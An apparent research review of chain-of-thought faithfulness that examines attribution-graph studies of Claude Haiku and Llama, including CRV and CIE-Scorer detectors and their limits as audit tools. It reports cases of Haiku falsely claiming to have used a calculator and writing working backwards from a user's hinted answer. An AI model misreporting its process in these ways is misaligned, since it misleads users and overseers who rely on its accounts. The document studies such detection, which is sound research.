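This is plausible, but the evidence is one sum and one reply. The team traced how Haiku produced 95 but not how it produced the explanation, so the graph doesn't show how Haiku came to describe the school method. The reply is also partly right, since Haiku does have a feature for 6+9. The question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous too. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might answer it by showing why 56 is correct. Haiku's reply correctly shows that the sum is 95, and is wrong only as a description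 of what happened inside the model.

Haiku also wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. If Haiku had written the working first, it could have used the carried 1 in that text when it added the tens, and the same explanation might have been true.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists calculation among the things that models can fail to describe accurately, but reports experiments in which models did describe their internal states correctly, though not consistently. It also points out that an accurate report can be ungrounded, meaning that the model would say the same thing whatever was happening inside it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests for grounding by altering a model's internal state and checking whether its report changes. Researchers could apply the same test to addition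 by suppressing Haiku's last-digit path, letting the model give a wrong answer, and asking how it got there. If it still described adding the ones and carrying, the description would clearly not depend on the calculation.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could fix the problem, and whether a model can explain its own internals better than other models can.

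### Three written calculations

Lindsey's team also traced cases where Haiku wrote its working before the final answer. Researchers call this written working, or chain of thought, faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

In the first case, Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it finding the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to write 0.8. This matches the working Haiku gave in its text.

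In the second, Haiku needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator. We know this is false without the graph, because Haiku had no calculator. In the graph, the team could also see no real calculation behind the number. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of saying something without caring whether it is true. They accept that Haiku might have done something they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. That would be a sensible way to guess, because the cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time, although those ranges make up only a tenth of the possible values.

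The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku had to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing by 5 and for 4/5, which lead to 0.8. Haiku therefore worked backwards from the hint to a cosine that would produce it. The real value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which is close enough to 0.8 that a reader might not notice the error.

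The team tested this by suppressing each group of features in Haiku itself, which weakened the later groups. Suppressing "say 8" or "4/5 → 0.8" made Haiku less likely to give a number beginning with 8. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also made it less likely to answer 0.8.

They then changed the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote working that ended at whatever number the user suggested. On the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct final answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

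This last test is the most convincing, and anyone could run it without a graph. It shows that the hint determines the answer to one problem but not the other. The graph adds an account of how the hint affects the answer, and suppressing the division features supports that account. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes attention as given. The team had also guessed the result before they looked, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. Searching a long chain of thought for an unknown flaw would be much harder.

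### A classifier for wrong steps

Lindsey's team wondered whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a signature that a program could recognise across prompts. A few months later, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues looked for a similar signature of wrong steps rather than unfaithful ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

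The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct expressions made of single-digit numbers, each with a total of 3, 5, 7 or 10 operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication), and split its written working into steps. A larger Llama model judged each step, and a program checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value. The researchers kept a label only if both methods agreed. They also discarded everything after the first mistake, because people disagreed about how to judge a valid calculation that used a wrong number from an earlier step. This left 155,434 arithmetic steps, of which 1.2% were wrong.

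The researchers trained per-layer transcoders for the model, drew an attribution graph for each step, and pruned it to the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence. They then reduced each graph to a fixed list of statistics of three kinds. Using all three kinds, they distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance.

| Statistics | Examples | AUROC without them |
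|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | Number of active features, probability of the likeliest next token | 0.896 |
| Nodes | Average and highest activation, influence, active features in each layer | 0.883 |
| Connections | Density of edges, hubs, shortest path from prompt to output | 0.909 |

The classifier is a gradient boosting model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs don't include what each feature represents. It might learn that wrong steps tend to have a very active feature in a late layer, but not whether that feature represents addition or French verbs.

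The best method that didn't use a graph scored 0.765 on arithmetic, using only the model's output scores. Probes on the model's activations scored about 0.54, little better than chance, but they read an average over the whole step, which may have blurred the relevant information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) instead reads activations at the "=" of three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, where the digits become easier to separate in deeper layers. A probe at the right token would be a fairer baseline for CRV and would need much less compute than CRV does.

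Even with an AUROC of 0.925, CRV would raise many false alarms in use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with the same error rate, it would find 114 of the 120 mistakes and raise about 3,700 false alarms, or 32 for each mistake found. The best competing method at this detection rate flags 63% of the correct steps.

### Does it detect a failed calculation?

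The classifier's success doesn't mean that it has found where the arithmetic goes wrong, because part of the signal could come from how Llama processes a mistake it has just written. Zhao and colleagues draw each graph at the last token of the step, when Llama has already written the result and is predicting what comes next. The graph for "7 * 14 = 98" therefore doesn't show how Llama got 98, whereas the graph of 36+59 shows how Haiku got 95.

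When the researchers instead drew the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being checked, the AUROC fell to 0.860, which still beats every method without a graph. The classifier may therefore partly be detecting situations in which Llama is likely to fail. Llama got 95% of final answers right with three operators and only 53% with ten, so difficulty helps predict errors. It can't be the only signal, because CRV still outperformed the other methods when the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operators.

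Two of the statistics measure the influence of error nodes, which represent the parts of the model's computation that the transcoders fail to capture. A classifier that used these statistics as a warning sign would detect mistakes partly from how poorly the graph explains the step.

The signs of error also differ between tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with expressions in Boolean logic and with GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

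| Trained on | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Boolean logic | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Word problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Best method without a graph | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The arithmetic classifier is little better than chance on word problems, even though they involve plenty of arithmetic. Many of the mistakes on these problems probably come from misreading the story. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of signs of error, but it needs examples of each. For a new kind of problem, someone would first have to label the model's mistakes.

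Zhao's team argues that the signs are causes and not just correlations, because the team used them to correct two of Llama's mistakes. In the first, Llama was evaluating 7*((5+9)+7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the team set this feature to zero, Llama added 7 to 14 and got the right answer. In the second, Llama evaluated −(5+(4*9)) as −42, and when the team strengthened a multiplication feature, it gave the correct answer, −41.

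These repairs show that the features can change which operation Llama writes next. But suppressing a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication would probably change the operation whatever had caused the mistake. The team reports no comparison with other features and no count of how many correct steps the same change would spoil. Also, neither mistake was in the arithmetic. 7 times 14 is 98, but Llama multiplied before it had finished the brackets.

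### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector for unfaithful reasoning. It compares a representation of the written reasoning with a representation of the computation behind it.

Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so the detector first picks a few tokens from each sentence. It discards tokens the model was almost certain to write. It replaces each remaining token with another, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. It keeps the tokens whose replacement causes the largest changes, then draws one small attribution graph per sentence, working back from the last token it kept.

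A neural network compresses each of these graphs into a vector, which serves as the internal description of the sentence. The external description is the average of the model's activations over the sentence at layer 15, converted to the same format. The detector then builds two graphs in which each node is a whole sentence. Edges connect each sentence to the next, with extra weight between sentences that have similar vectors.

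The unfaithfulness score s is the distance between the two graphs:

s = min over π of Σ [α (A(i, j) − A′(k, l))² + (1 − α) ‖xᵢ − x′ₖ‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ

Here xᵢ is the vector for sentence i in one graph, x′ₖ is the vector for sentence k in the other, and A and A′ hold the graphs' edges. The table π matches sentences between the two graphs, and the formula uses the best match. The constant α sets how much the edges count compared with the vectors. Training pushes s towards zero for reasoning labelled faithful, and above a fixed margin for reasoning labelled unfaithful.

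The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on four kinds of question. The table shows how often each method gave the right label for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69% | out of memory | 53% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78% | 68% | 61% |
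| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 77% | 63% | 74% |
| Biology and medicine (HLE-Bio) | 78% | out of memory | 70% |

Shen and colleagues swap the last two CIE-Scorer figures elsewhere in the paper, but this makes little difference, and the lead on algebra is small in any case. If the chains of thought are spread evenly over models and question types, there are well under 100 for each combination, so three percentage points are at most three cases. But CIE-Scorer takes much less computation than CRV, tracing about two-thirds fewer tokens and using roughly half the memory.

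The bigger problem is that people assigned the labels without seeing the model's computation. They looked for observable signs of unfaithfulness, mainly reasoning made up to justify an answer already chosen and steps that don't really connect to the question or the answer. Haiku's account of 36+59 has neither sign, since it is clear, correct and leads to 95, so an annotator would probably have called it faithful. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict a careful reader's judgment, so it could learn to classify an account as faithful even when it doesn't match the computation, as the graph showed for 36+59.

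The distance isn't an independent measurement of mismatch either, because both descriptions come from inside the model and training adjusts them so that their distance agrees with the labels. Apart from CRV, the methods in the comparison don't appear to learn from the labels, which gives CIE-Scorer an advantage unrelated to circuits. The team removed or simplified several parts of the detector and found that each change made it perform worse, but they didn't try a classifier trained on the layer-15 activations alone. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the attribution graphs contribute.

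One result does support the method by showing that the detector distinguishes two kinds of fault. For reasoning made up after the fact, the label correlated more with differences between the sentence vectors (0.58) than with differences between the edges (0.22). For disconnected chains, the pattern was reversed (0.24 and 0.61). As with CRV, though, training on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. Most pairs of training and test questions that included AQuA kept less than half of the usual F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. But training on biology and testing on logic worked as well as training on logic.

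### Correct, faithful, or neither

The word "unfaithful" covers different things in this research. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also trains a classifier on attribution graphs, for answers based on retrieved documents, and contrasts "unfaithful" answers with correct ones. But working can be correct without describing what the model did, and it can describe what the model did while being wrong:

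| Working | Is it correct? | Does it match the model's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| 36+59, explained afterwards | yes | mostly not |
| Square root of 0.64 | yes | yes |
| Cosine, with a claimed calculator | no | no calculation visible |
| Cosine, with a hint | no | no, the model worked backwards |
| 7*((5+9)+7) = 105 | no | probably, it did multiply too early |

CRV should flag the last row and pass the first, while a detector for unfaithfulness should do the opposite. A warning from either only means that a step resembles other steps with the same label. Someone still has to examine the graph, find an alternative explanation and test it in the model, as Lindsey's team did for the hint.

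Another option is to make the written working produce the answer. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write a graph of the calculation, which an ordinary program then executes. For arithmetic, this guarantees that the stated steps lead to the stated result, but it doesn't show how the model decided which steps to write.

### When the graph shows nothing

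The three mismatches in Haiku are not equally well supported. For the hinted cosine, the graph shows an alternative mechanism, interventions confirm it, and Haiku's behaviour changes when the hint changes. For 36+59, the graph shows an alternative mechanism that passed most of its tests, but the claim that Haiku doesn't also carry depends on not having found a carry. For the claimed calculator, the only evidence is that the graph shows no calculation.

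A graph that doesn't show a calculation is only weak evidence that the model didn't do it, because the method often misses things. Lindsey's team says its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Suppose, very roughly, that a graph reveals a real calculation a quarter of the time and never shows one that didn't happen. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the calculation didn't happen, a graph without it should raise that to only 57%. The team draws a similar conclusion about safety audits, saying that finding no problem would be only a "very modest update" against the model being dangerous.

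Researchers could use arithmetic to measure how often the graphs miss a calculation. They could place several hundred sums in longer pieces of written working, choosing only sums that the model gets right and is unlikely to have memorised, and count how often the graph shows a recognisable addition. If it did so 95% of the time, a reader who saw no addition in the graph for a similar sum could raise the chance that the model did not do the addition from 50% to about 95%.
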